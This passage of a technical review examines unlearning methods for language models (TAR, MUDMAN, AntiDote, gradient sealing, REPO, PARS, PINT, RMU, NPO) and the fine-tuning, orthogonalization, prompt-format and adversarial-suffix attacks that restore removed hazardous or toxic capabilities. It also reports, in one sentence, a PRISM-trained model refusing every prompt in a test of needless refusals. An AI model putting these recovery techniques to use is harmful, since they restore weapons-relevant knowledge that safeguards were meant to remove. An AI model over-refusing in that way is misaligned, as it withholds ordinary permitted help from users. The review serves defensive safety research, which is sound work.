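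TAR keeps MLAC's simulated attacker but drops the reversed loss, which is an important change for the question of gradient reversal. TAR also has no separate adversary that takes the features as input, because its attacker is a fine-tuned copy of the whole model.

#### Results against up to 26 attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version with 26 fine-tuning attacks and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions with 24 each. They ran each attack for 500 steps with three random seeds. The attacks trained on forget text, retain text, a mixture of the two or, for biology, hazardous text that TAR had not trained on. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the recovered share calculated from it. General accuracy comes from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, without the subjects closest to the removed one.

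| WMDP subject | Method | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | – |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | – |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 91% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | none |
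| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | – |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 75% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 22% |

On average, TAR is far more robust than RMU, but it lowers general accuracy by 7.5 to 12.6 points. A weaker setting for biology kept general accuracy at 62.5%, but the score after attack rose to 39.9%.

Results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Of the 26 attacks on the biology version, 18 left accuracy at 30% or below, two raised it to 43–44%, and six raised it to between 52% and 68%. The attack that reached 68%, a recovered share of 94%, trained only a small set of added weights. A real attacker can try several methods and keep the most effective one, so the result of the strongest attack matters more than the average.

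A low score after an attack doesn't mean that the knowledge is missing, either. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever TAR kept the hazardous score low, the attacked model also did badly on general questions. TAR seems to work largely by making the attack wreck the model. That could still deter an attacker, but legitimate users may also end up with a broken model if their data contains text like the forget set. Fine-tuning on unrelated material didn't cause this damage. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its hazardous score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

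#### What the simulated attacks contribute

With only TAR's random-vector stage, the biology score started at 27.3% and averaged 61.6% after the fine-tuning attacks. With only its simulated attacks, the score started at 47.3% and averaged 35.5% afterwards. So the random-vector stage suppresses the knowledge in the released model, and the simulated attacks provide almost all the resistance to fine-tuning.

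When Tamirisa and colleagues increased the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer with each increase. Henderson and colleagues' experiment also showed that longer simulations gave longer protection.

The protection also depended on which attacks TAR had simulated. An early version was not trained against attacks that combined retain text with forget text, and two such attacks raised its biology score to an average of 58.7%. After the team added a short attack of this kind to the training, the same two attacks raised the score to only 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but developers can't patch weights that are already public.

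### MUDMAN: training one attacker for longer

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) also train a copy of the model on the forget set and apply the copy's unlearning gradient to the main model. They alternate between updating the copy and updating the main model, and replace the copy only occasionally, rather than simulating many short attacks. In early experiments, one copy trained for a long time worked better than several trained briefly.

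Sondej and colleagues also offer a hypothesis for why simulated attacks help, though they don't test it directly. Ordinary unlearning may only make the harmful parts of a network dormant. Gradients barely reach a dormant part, so further unlearning can't erase it. Training the copy on the forget set reactivates that part, so gradients can reach it again. Similarly, in the two-weight example, v gets a gradient only after the attack has restored w.

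MUDMAN's main addition is disruption masking, which applies the unlearning update to a weight only if it moves that weight in the same direction as an update that would improve performance on the retain set. This is meant to prevent damage to useful abilities, whereas most methods try to repair it afterwards. MUDMAN also rescales its unlearning gradients to a constant size, because they otherwise become very small late in training.

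The team tested three models, with 14 million, 135 million and about one billion parameters. The tasks included removing the ability to write Python and removing knowledge of molecular biology, which was measured with WMDP's biology questions. Every method got the same amount of computation for unlearning, followed by the same period of fine-tuning on the forget subject. The team searched hundreds of settings for each method. In the WMDP tests, they rejected any setting that lowered accuracy by more than one point on MMLU, excluding its biology and health questions.

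Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, and that disruption masking accounted for most of the gain. But they compared it with a simplified TAR that lacked the random-vector stage. The omission may not matter much, since that stage added almost nothing to TAR's score after attack in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests.

The biology test could show only a small difference, because the model without any unlearning scored just 43.5% after the same fine-tuning, and guessing would be expected to score 25%. The search also selected settings for their resistance to one attack, so the scores may overstate resistance to others. Sondej and colleagues recommend Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts, which they did not run, to find out whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

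### AntiDote: a network that generates attacks

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated fine-tuning attack with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes the language model's features on a harmful prompt as input and produces a small patch to the model's weights that should make the model comply. The two networks train in turns, the hypernetwork to make the patched model prefer harmful answers and the language model to prefer safe answers despite the patch. A separate loss, calculated without the patch, preserves the model's normal abilities.

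AntiDote is closer to gradient reversal than TAR is, because it also uses a separate adversary that takes the model's features as input, and the two networks are trained toward opposite goals. Its adversary generates a patch to the model's weights instead of predicting a label as a classifier would. Generating a patch takes much less compute than fine-tuning a copy of the model. However, the model is never trained against a real fine-tuning attack, so its robustness depends on how well the patches imitate one.

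Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data and measured the share of unsafe answers. On Gemma 3 27B, AntiDote reduced this share to 9.8%, compared with 44.2% for ordinary safety training, 33.0% for TAR and 13.5% for Booster, another defence against harmful fine-tuning. AntiDote wasn't always the best, however. For example, on Aya Expanse 8B the share was 9.6% with Booster and 9.8% with AntiDote.

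The test measures whether a model gives harmful answers, so it tests refusals more than knowledge. AntiDote trains the model to prefer a safe answer but does nothing to erase the information in the harmful one. A developer could use AntiDote to make refusals last longer, but the results give little reason to think it removes hazardous knowledge.

### Gradient sealing: weakening the gradients that an attacker needs

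*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a simulated attack only to decide where to intervene. The method briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text and records which of its gates (units that control how much of a signal passes through part of a layer) become more active. It then discards the copy and trains the original model to keep those gates nearly shut on hazardous text.

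This should slow down fine-tuning because gates in Llama and Qwen models use the SiLU function, and the gradient that reaches a gate's weights is proportional to SiLU's slope. The slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 and about −0.03 at −5, so a strongly negative input gives the attacker a very weak gradient on that gate. The full method also suppresses hazardous answers directly and trains on a retain set.

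Li, Wang and colleagues first checked on Qwen3.5-2B whether the copy identifies the right places. The parts of the network that changed most in the copy also tended to change most when they fine-tuned the model on separate facts about the same subjects. Blocking updates to the top 10% of these parts reduced learning by 24%. This supports the idea, but it also means the other 90% could still do most of the learning.

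#### Results on WMDP

The WMDP tests used Zephyr-7B, with separate documents for the defence and the attack. Each attack lasted 150 updates. After 125 updates, the biology score was 34.1% with gradient sealing and 65.4% without a defence. The cybersecurity scores were 30.2% and 43.8%, respectively.

Older methods did almost as well as gradient sealing in this test. RMU scored 34.8% on biology at the same point, a difference of about nine questions out of 1,273, and it beat gradient sealing on the other two biology measures. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, by contrast, RMU's biology score rose to 64.9% after 500 steps. Those tests used different models, but the attacks also differed in size. The 150 updates used 2,400 training examples in all, while a typical attack on TAR used 32,000. The smaller attack was probably too weak to distinguish a durable defence from a fragile one.

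#### Results on facts the model never knew

The team also tried to stop models from learning about invented authors that the models had never encountered. The undefended model was never trained on these authors either, so the defence has to make learning harder than it would be for a model with no relevant knowledge, which is more than complete removal requires.

Gradient sealing could help a lot when the defender had the same facts as the attacker. On Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the extraction score, a measure of how readily the model reproduces the answers, from 90.9% to 45.1% after five epochs. A developer can't know exactly which text an attacker will use, so it is more realistic to test the method with the defender using different facts about the same authors. In that setting, Qwen3.5-9B's score was 92.9%, slightly worse than with no defence. The method lowered the score on four of the five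 smaller models, by less than five points each, and raised it slightly on Llama 3.2 3B.

### Independent tests of TAR

The most thorough outside test of a simulated-attack defence is by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Henderson, who had led the work on MLAC, is a co-author. The team tested TAR, which was originally claimed to resist fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and a related method called RepNoise. They mostly used the original code, models and data, and changed one detail at a time.

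They first repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biology version, running each for 1,000 steps with five random seeds. In the original results, two of these attacks failed and the third reached about 45%. The new runs varied widely, and the old results fell within their range. But for each attack the best of the five runs reached more than 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning, so an attacker could have broken the defence by running the same attack a few more times.

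The attacks succeeded consistently after small changes to the training settings or a switch to a widely used fine-tuning library. Qi and colleagues traced this sensitivity to the first few updates of the attack. On a TAR model, these updates produced extremely large gradients, which seemed to change the weights so much that the model stopped working. When an attack avoided this disruption, its loss fell smoothly towards zero. TAR had apparently found a starting point from which common settings fail, but had not made the knowledge itself hard to recover.

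#### Recovery from the retain set

The most informative attack used only the retain set, the biology text whose content TAR was designed to preserve. This text should not have contained the hazardous knowledge, yet fine-tuning on it largely restored the WMDP biology score. The model is unlikely to have learned so much from this text, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RepNoise, which is meant to remove harmful information by pushing features towards noise, failed in a similar way when fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

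Qi and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge from an early version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard format, but more than 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also criticise how the original results were averaged. The first version of TAR was tested against 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology data with different settings. The most effective attacks trained a small set of added weights, but there were only two of them, so they had little influence on the average.

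#### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this in the final version of their paper. They found two faults in their earlier work:

- The retain data contained a significant amount of forget material, which had caused the weakness to chat-format questions. They cleaned the data and trained new models.
- A fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had presented the data only in orders that TAR had already met in training. With the fault corrected, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps as Qi and colleagues.

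They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. They report that the protection held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, regardless of the order of the data. The results in the table above come from these corrected tests and still include the six attacks that raised the biology score above 50%.

The two teams' results on retain text are still hard to reconcile. In Tamirisa and colleagues' final tests, two 500-step attacks on this text left the biology score at 24%, while Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step attack largely restored it. The longer attack also used different settings, so we can't tell which change mattered. Either way, the failure of the shorter attacks doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because a longer attack on the same kind of text largely brought it back.

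Qi and colleagues recommend that developers repeat attacks with different seeds, design attacks for the particular defence and state exactly which attacks it should withstand. The tests of the newer methods fall short of this. Sondej and colleagues used one fixed fine-tuning procedure for each task, and Li, Wang and colleagues used a single short procedure on WMDP. Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote with 52 kinds of attack, but many of them, such as role-playing and adversarial suffixes, change only the prompt and not the weights.

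## The direct test on language models: erasing toxic text features

REPO, short for representation erasure-based preference optimization, is the closest published test of gradient reversal as a durable unlearning method for language models. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, who had earlier built SURE for image classifiers, describe it as making the features of toxic text converge on those of harmless text. When they attacked the unlearned models with a short run of fine-tuning, it restored 15% to 32% of the toxicity that REPO had removed, less than for most rival methods. However, the experiment can't distinguish toxicity that was still in the weights from toxicity that the attack taught, and toxic language is a very different target from knowledge about weapons.

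### Paired texts and a token-level adversary

The training data consists of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. Each pair has one prompt and two continuations. The benign continuation comes from greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word. The toxic one comes from a method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's word choice. The toxic continuations form the forget set and the benign ones form the retain set.

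Kumar and colleagues recommended training on pairs that differ only in the unwanted concept, and these pairs come fairly close. Because both texts continue the same prompt, the adversary can't easily separate them by subject. But greedy text tends to be more repetitive than steered text, so the adversary can use repetition as well as toxicity to separate them.

The adversary is a domain-label adversary with a single hidden layer of 16 units. It reads the features of every token after the model's last block and predicts whether the token belongs to a toxic or a benign text. Its loss, L_adv, is the one given for a domain-label adversary in the theory section, averaged over all tokens. The retain loss, L_retain, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions, averaged over the benign tokens. Each training step updates the adversary to lower L_adv and then updates the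 model:

θ ← θ − η ∇[α L_retain − (1 − α) L_adv]

The GRL supplies the minus sign in front of L_adv. The adversary takes the last block's output as input, so its reversed gradient reaches every block of the model. The weight α was 0.2 for the GPT-2 models and 0.5 for Gemma-2B. The algorithm applies α to the retain loss, as above, but the paper's list of settings describes it as the weight on the adversary's loss, so it is unclear whether the adversary had 80% or 20% of the weight on GPT-2.

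### Why matched features should change what the model writes

Sepahvand and colleagues argue that most alignment methods suppress toxic outputs but leave in place the features that produce them. If training removes those features, the model should no longer be able to generate toxic text.

The step from features to words is short, because only the output layer comes after the last block. Let P(w | h) be the probability that this layer gives to the next word w when the features are h. If h has distribution p in toxic texts and q in benign ones, and gradient reversal makes p and q equal, then

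Σ p(h) P(w | h) = Σ q(h) P(w | h)

If the features match perfectly, the model is on average no more likely to choose an insult in the middle of a toxic text than in the middle of a benign one. The retain loss keeps its behaviour on benign text, where insults are rare, close to the original model's. For example, if the original model gave insults 5% of the probability in toxic texts and 0.1% in benign texts, both figures would be about 0.1% after matching.

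This is the argument behind TEA's guarantee for image generators. REPO also covers a language model's partial answers, because its adversary takes the features of partly written toxic texts as input.

The adversary does not directly affect the model's choice of the first word at which the two continuations diverge. Both follow the same prompt, and the model reads from left to right, so the prompt's features are identical in both texts and the adversary cannot use them to tell the texts apart. It acts only on what the model does after that word. Any change in the choice of the word itself has to come from the effect of training on shared weights.

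### Toxicity before and after relearning

Sepahvand and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B, none of which had received safety training. They scored the generated text with the Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater. The prompts came from the paired data and from the challenge set of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,199 prompts designed to elicit toxic text.

They compared REPO with four other methods:

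- Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the forget text less likely than it was under the original model.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the benign continuation to the toxic one.
- RMU pushes features on the forget text towards a random vector.
- Circuit breakers push those features away from their original direction.

The main relearning attack fine-tuned each unlearned model for three epochs on ten toxic examples, with results averaged over three runs. The table gives toxicity after unlearning and after the attack, with the recovered share in brackets. The shares are calculated from the published scores.

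| | GPT-2 Medium, paired data | GPT-2 Medium, RealToxicityPrompts | Gemma-2B, paired data | Gemma-2B, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.208 | 0.486 |
| REPO | 0.116 → 0.169 (32%) | 0.206 → 0.294 (29%) | 0.083 → 0.108 (20%) | 0.215 → 0.257 (15%) |
| NPO | 0.143 → 0.202 (43%) | 0.230 → 0.377 (52%) | 0.247 → 0.255 (–) | 0.439 → 0.461 (47%) |
| DPO | 0.144 → 0.200 (41%) | 0.224 → 0.357 (46%) | 0.146 → 0.169 (37%) | 0.244 → 0.304 (25%) |
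| RMU | 0.215 → 0.253 (58%) | 0.363 → 0.463 (67%) | 0.206 → 0.329 (–) | 0.356 → 0.579 (172%) |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 → 0.438 (198%) | 0.332 → 0.678 (191%) | 0.160 → 0.161 (2%) | 0.412 → 0.402 (none) |

REPO has the lowest toxicity in every column, both before and after the attack. On GPT-2 Medium it also has the lowest recovered share.

On Gemma-2B, circuit breakers have the lowest recovered share, with the attack restoring only 2% of the toxicity they had removed on paired data, against 20% for REPO. But circuit breakers had removed only 0.048, while REPO had removed 0.125, so the REPO model was still much less toxic after the attack. A developer choosing between the two would care more about the final score than the recovered share. The dashes mark cases where the share has no useful meaning, because NPO had raised toxicity and RMU had lowered it by only 0.002.

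The second attack used benign text from the retain set, 100 examples according to the paper's appendix. It hardly affected REPO, whose largest rise was from 0.083 to 0.089. This is weak evidence of erasure because fine-tuning on the benign texts probably changed the weights very little. The texts consist of highly probable words, and REPO's retain loss had preserved the model's predictions on this kind of text.

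The paper's text confuses the two attacks. It gives 0.119 as REPO's score on GPT-2 Medium after relearning from forget samples, but the results table lists that as the score after relearning from retain samples. The correct figure is 0.169. Some of the DPO results may also be wrong. On Gemma-2B, DPO's scores after the two attacks are identical to three decimal places on each set of prompts, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

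#### Attacks without fine-tuning

REPO did best against adversarial prompts. Sepahvand and colleagues used an enhanced version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model produce unwanted text. The attack raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 0.206 to 0.208 with REPO, and from 0.224 to 0.660 with DPO.

Another attack, orthogonalization, deletes a single direction from the model's features to try to disable whatever suppresses the behaviour. It had almost no effect on REPO on Gemma-2B. On GPT-2 Medium, it raised toxicity from 0.206 to 0.308, recovering 33% of the toxicity REPO had removed, slightly more than the fine-tuning attack recovered on the same prompts. Orthogonalization doesn't teach the model any toxic text, so it must have exposed toxicity that was already there. REPO had therefore left a substantial part of the behaviour in place,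 at least on this model.

#### Effects on ordinary abilities

REPO did little damage to the models' other abilities. Gemma-2B scored 41.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before unlearning and 42.2% after. On ordinary text, GPT-2 Small's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 28.0 to 28.2. A perplexity of 28 corresponds to choosing evenly among 28 words at each step.

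REPO raised the model's perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, so the model became worse at predicting toxic text but kept some ability to do so. RMU raised perplexity to about 2,080, and the resulting model produced mostly unintelligible text on toxic prompts.

### Which parts of the method matter

Sepahvand and colleagues compared several versions of the method on GPT-2 Small.

| Version | Toxicity, paired data | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on ordinary text |
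|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.282 | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary training on benign text, no adversary | 0.237 | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style objective | 0.202 | 0.375 | 34.0 |
| REPO with a one-layer adversary | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO with a two-layer adversary | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 |

The first and last rows show the effect of gradient reversal most clearly. Without an adversary, REPO's retain loss would start at zero and training would not change the model, so the entire drop in toxicity from 0.512 to 0.191 depends on the adversary.

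REPO's advantage over the SURE-style objective is harder to interpret, because much of the gain in perplexity may come from its better retain loss. REPO uses a Kullback–Leibler retain loss, whereas SURE trains on the correct answers for the retain set. For a language model, that means training on the benign continuations. The second row of the table shows that this alone makes the model much worse on ordinary text, perhaps because greedily decoded text is so repetitive.

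A one-layer adversary, which can detect only linear patterns, removed less toxicity than one with a hidden layer. Neither adversary is large. Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries had at least 300 hidden units, and fresh probes still recovered the writer's race from the features. The comparison of attacks on REPO doesn't include a fresh probe, so we don't know how much a stronger classifier could still detect.

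Sepahvand and colleagues finally compared an adversary that reads one token at a time with one that reads features averaged over short segments. The token-level adversary largely confined the changes to the toxic words, while averaging spread them to neighbouring harmless tokens and worsened the trade-off between removal and general ability. Such precision may be harder to achieve with hazardous knowledge, since a dangerous explanation can consist entirely of ordinary technical words.

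### Suppressed or erased

Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's durability to deep edits that erase toxic representations. Their own measurements give a more mixed picture.

In a language model's feed-forward layers, each neuron has a key vector, which determines when the neuron activates, and a value vector, which it then adds to the features. Some value vectors make toxic words more likely. The team compared these vectors before and after unlearning for the 2,000 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity. REPO changed their direction only slightly more than DPO and NPO did, and the cosine similarity to the original vectors stayed very close to 1. The strength of the neurons' activations changed much more.

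Cosine similarity doesn't measure length, so the vectors may have shrunk. If they haven't, the components that write toxic content into the features are still present, and the model has mainly stopped activating them. This resembles the one-weight example from the theory section, where the upper layers could use the signal as soon as it returned.

The location of the changes raises a similar doubt. REPO altered features mostly in the later layers, which the team presents as a strength. In Song and Shmatikov's tests on face images, an adversary at the top of the network also changed mainly the late layers, but an attacker who reused the earlier layers was barely hindered, and nobody has run that test on REPO.

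REPO moved the weights further overall than DPO and NPO did, and the paper cites earlier evidence that larger changes make relearning harder. But REPO's learning rate was also five times DPO's on both models, and it was five times NPO's on GPT-2 Medium and ten times NPO's on Gemma-2B. We can't tell how much of the extra distance, or of the extra robustness, comes from gradient reversal and how much from the higher learning rate. NPO also failed to reduce toxicity on Gemma-2B's paired data, which suggests that better settings could have made it a stronger competitor.

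#### Ten examples and no control

The main attack used ten examples three times each, so it involved at most 30 updates. O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps, and TAR's resistance at 500 steps largely disappeared at 1,000. Sepahvand and colleagues also varied the number of toxic examples from 10 to 50 on GPT-2 Small. REPO stayed ahead of DPO and NPO throughout, but even the largest of these attacks was small.

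Short attacks can make very different methods look equally durable. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on Harry Potter passages and measured how well they answered questions about the story. After 50 steps, their own method, PRISM, and NPO both scored 0.3, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that both had erased the books. After 100 steps, PRISM scored 33.0 and NPO scored 34.1.

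The circuit breaker results show why a never-trained control would have been useful. On GPT-2 Medium's paired data, the attack raised toxicity from 0.120 to 0.438, far above the original model's 0.281. The attack can't have only restored what unlearning removed, so it must also have taught the model to be more toxic. Some or all of REPO's 32% could likewise come from new learning.

A control would have to be a language model that had never read toxic text, fine-tuned on the same ten examples. The main text of the paper has no such model, and its comparison of attacks also omits the original model after the same fine-tuning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) includes a control that never read the removed text. Its models store knowledge from a particular source in a component that the developer can switch off. With the Harry Potter component off, a model relearned the books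 at the same rate as one retrained without them.

Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts would be difficult to adapt to toxic text, because it needs items that give no information about one another. Training a model on some insults may well teach it to produce others.

### From toxic style to hazardous knowledge

Toxicity is close to an ideal target for a domain-label adversary because the label the adversary predicts is almost the same as the harm, and a few words are usually enough to identify a toxic text. With hazardous knowledge, the harm depends on whether an answer is correct, and features that match perfectly across domains can still contain every answer.

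The two also differ in what an attacker needs to restore. A language model learns offensive words from an enormous range of text, and the attacker needs to restore only the tendency to use them. Knowledge about a pathogen consists of many separate facts, some of which may appear in only a few documents. If REPO erased such facts from the weights, ten examples couldn't restore the ones they didn't contain. If it only stopped the model from using them, ten examples might restore many at once. The toxicity results don't show which would happen.

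Nobody appears to have tested REPO, or any other GRL-based method, on WMDP under a fine-tuning attack. Sepahvand and colleagues say that the method could in principle remove any capability, but leave this to later work. The abstract of the version accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML still mentions only toxicity, and no independent replication seems to exist. The researchers also used small models, although they consider it straightforward to apply the method to larger ones. The closest experiments on hazardous knowledge or factual recall each omit some part of this test.

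#### Task-label adversaries at several layers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, come closest to a version of gradient reversal aimed at content. Their method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), attaches a decoder to each of four layers and trains it to predict the next word of the forget text from that layer's features. In the terms used here, these are task-label adversaries. The model minimises

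L_forget + α L_retain − (β/n) Σ L_i

where L_i is the loss of the decoder at layer i after it has been optimised against the current model, n is the number of decoders, and β sets the strength of the removal. L_forget is the NPO loss, so the adversaries add to an existing method.

The team ran 75-step relearning attacks on a small part of the forget set. On MUSE-News, a test that uses BBC articles, they measured how closely the model reproduced the articles and how well it answered questions about them. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, they measured how often the model's answers implied the correct ones. The recovered shares are again calculated from the published scores.

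| Test | Original | PARS: before → after attack | Recovered share | NPO: before → after attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, reproducing articles | 56.3 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 47% | 0.3 → 41.5 | 74% |
| News, answering questions | 63.7 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 22% | 41.3 → 50.1 | 39% |
| Invented authors | 26.7 | 13.0 → 20.4 | 54% | 18.6 → 20.4 | 22% |

The adversaries clearly helped on the news articles, though nearly half of the removed ability to reproduce them still came back. On the invented authors, PARS removed more than NPO but lost its whole advantage in 75 steps. According to the paper's text, PARS's two news scores after the attack were 61% and 19% lower than those of SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, but the reductions calculated from the paper's table are 35% and 10%.

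PARS also seems to overshoot. The paper uses a membership test that measures how many standard deviations each word's probability is from the model's average for that position, then averages the scores of the least likely 40% of words. On the invented authors, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The paper treats lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen these texts would be unlikely to rate their words a hundred standard deviations less likely than average, so the score may reveal what the model was trained to forget. The next-word loss has no upper limit, and PARS seems to have the same weakness as gradient ascent.

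Reisizadeh and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to look for leaks in other methods' features, but they did not apply PARS to them.

#### Related methods on WMDP

Yan and colleagues tested their method, PRISM, on WMDP's biology questions. PRISM trains a probe to separate harmful from harmless features, freezes it, and then trains the model until the probe classifies the forget text as harmless. This isn't fully adversarial, because a frozen probe can't adapt if the encoder moves the signal somewhere else, where a fresh probe might still find it. In the main experiments on WMDP, the team attacked PRISM only with jailbreaks. When an attacker supplied the first 15 tokens of a harmful answer, 29% of the PRISM-trained model's responses were harmful, compared with 38% for the original model. The PRISM-trained model also refused every prompt in a test of needless refusals, which suggests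 that PRISM may work partly by making the model refuse.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, dispense with the adversary. Their method, PINT, makes the model's final features independent of the next word in the forget text, using HSIC, the statistic behind Obliviator. This closes the loophole in the theory section's yes-or-no example. A feature that encodes the answer there is independent of the domain, but it isn't independent of the next word when the next word is the answer. The team proves that

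M − M₀ ≤ C √HSIC

where M is the share of words in the forget text that the model predicts correctly, M₀ is the share it would get right by guessing, and C is a number that depends on how sharply the model's predictions change with its features. If HSIC falls to zero and C stays finite, the model can do no better than guess from those features.

PINT also removed facts while largely preserving closely related ones. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then used unlearning methods to remove the occupations of 256 of them. Both PINT and RMU brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance, but accuracy on the same people's university subjects fell from 99% to 97% with PINT and to 19% with RMU. This selectivity would be valuable for dual-use biology, where the knowledge to keep and the knowledge to remove often concern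 the same organisms.

On Llama-3-70B, a model about 200 times the size of GPT-2 Medium, PINT lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and accuracy on MMLU by 0.2 points. The main experiments include no fine-tuning attack, so they don't show whether an attacker with the weights could restore the knowledge.

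## Fine-tuning tests of other unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge

Researchers have attacked other unlearning methods on WMDP many times, and most of those methods failed. They have attacked RMU most often. RMU is closely related to gradient reversal because both edit a model's internal features, but RMU pushes those features towards a random target and trains no adversary, so its failures are evidence about gradient reversal only by analogy. Some newer methods have resisted attacks much better, at least in their developers' own tests.

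### RMU and NPO

RMU picks a random direction u before training starts and keeps it fixed. Let h(t) be the features of token t at the chosen layer, h₀(t) the same token's features in the original model, and c a number that sets how far away the target lies. The loss has two terms:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over harmless text

RMU's forget term pulls the activations of every hazardous token towards the same point, regardless of what information they carry, whereas gradient reversal has no fixed target. RMU also makes hazardous text easier to distinguish from harmless text in the model's activations, while a domain-label adversary trains the model to make the two harder to distinguish.

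*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as acting almost like a switch that is very sensitive to keywords. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the features of every later token in the prompt.

NPO works on the model's outputs instead. Let r be the probability of a forget text under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. The loss for that text is

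L_NPO = (2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

where β controls how fast the pressure fades. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, a passage that has become ten billion times less likely has a factor of only 0.18. Such ratios are easy to reach, because the probability of a passage is a product over hundreds of words. NPO therefore eases off where gradient ascent would go on damaging the model. Even so, it quickly wrecked the model in Łucki and colleagues' first trials on WMDP, and they had to add a retain loss.

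### Ten examples of harmless biology

Łucki and colleagues attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, their own NPO model, and a model they trained with DPO to refuse questions on the same subjects. The third let them compare unlearning with ordinary refusal training. They ran each attack for three passes over its examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, followed in brackets by the recovered share, which is calculated from the published scores. The original model scored 64.4%.

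| Method | Before attack | After 5 forget examples | After 10 retain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 (94%) | 61.6 (92%) |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 (51%) | 52.7 (66%) |
| DPO refusals | 27.9 | 57.3 (81%) | 57.0 (80%) |

With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered completely. A model can't learn the answers to 1,273 questions from ten examples, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The retain examples came from WMDP's biology retain set and covered the same broad subject without the hazardous material, although Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated.

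RMU was easier to reverse than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO was the most durable of the three and showed signs of deeper unlearning, but it lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers from the features at each layer, using the model's own output layer as the probe. At the best layer, this scored 31.8% for RMU, 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for DPO. The answers were therefore hardest to read from RMU's features, although its removal was the least durable. They also deleted one direction from the features at each layer, which raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. This attack changed no weights, so it confirmed how shallow the removal was.

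### Held-out facts and an 88% recovery rate

Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts avoids the objection that even harmless biology text might help a model guess some answers. They applied it to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, or training on wrong answers. They counted only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were meant to keep.

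For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The recovery rate is higher than the recovered share, but by either measure most of the knowledge survived unlearning.

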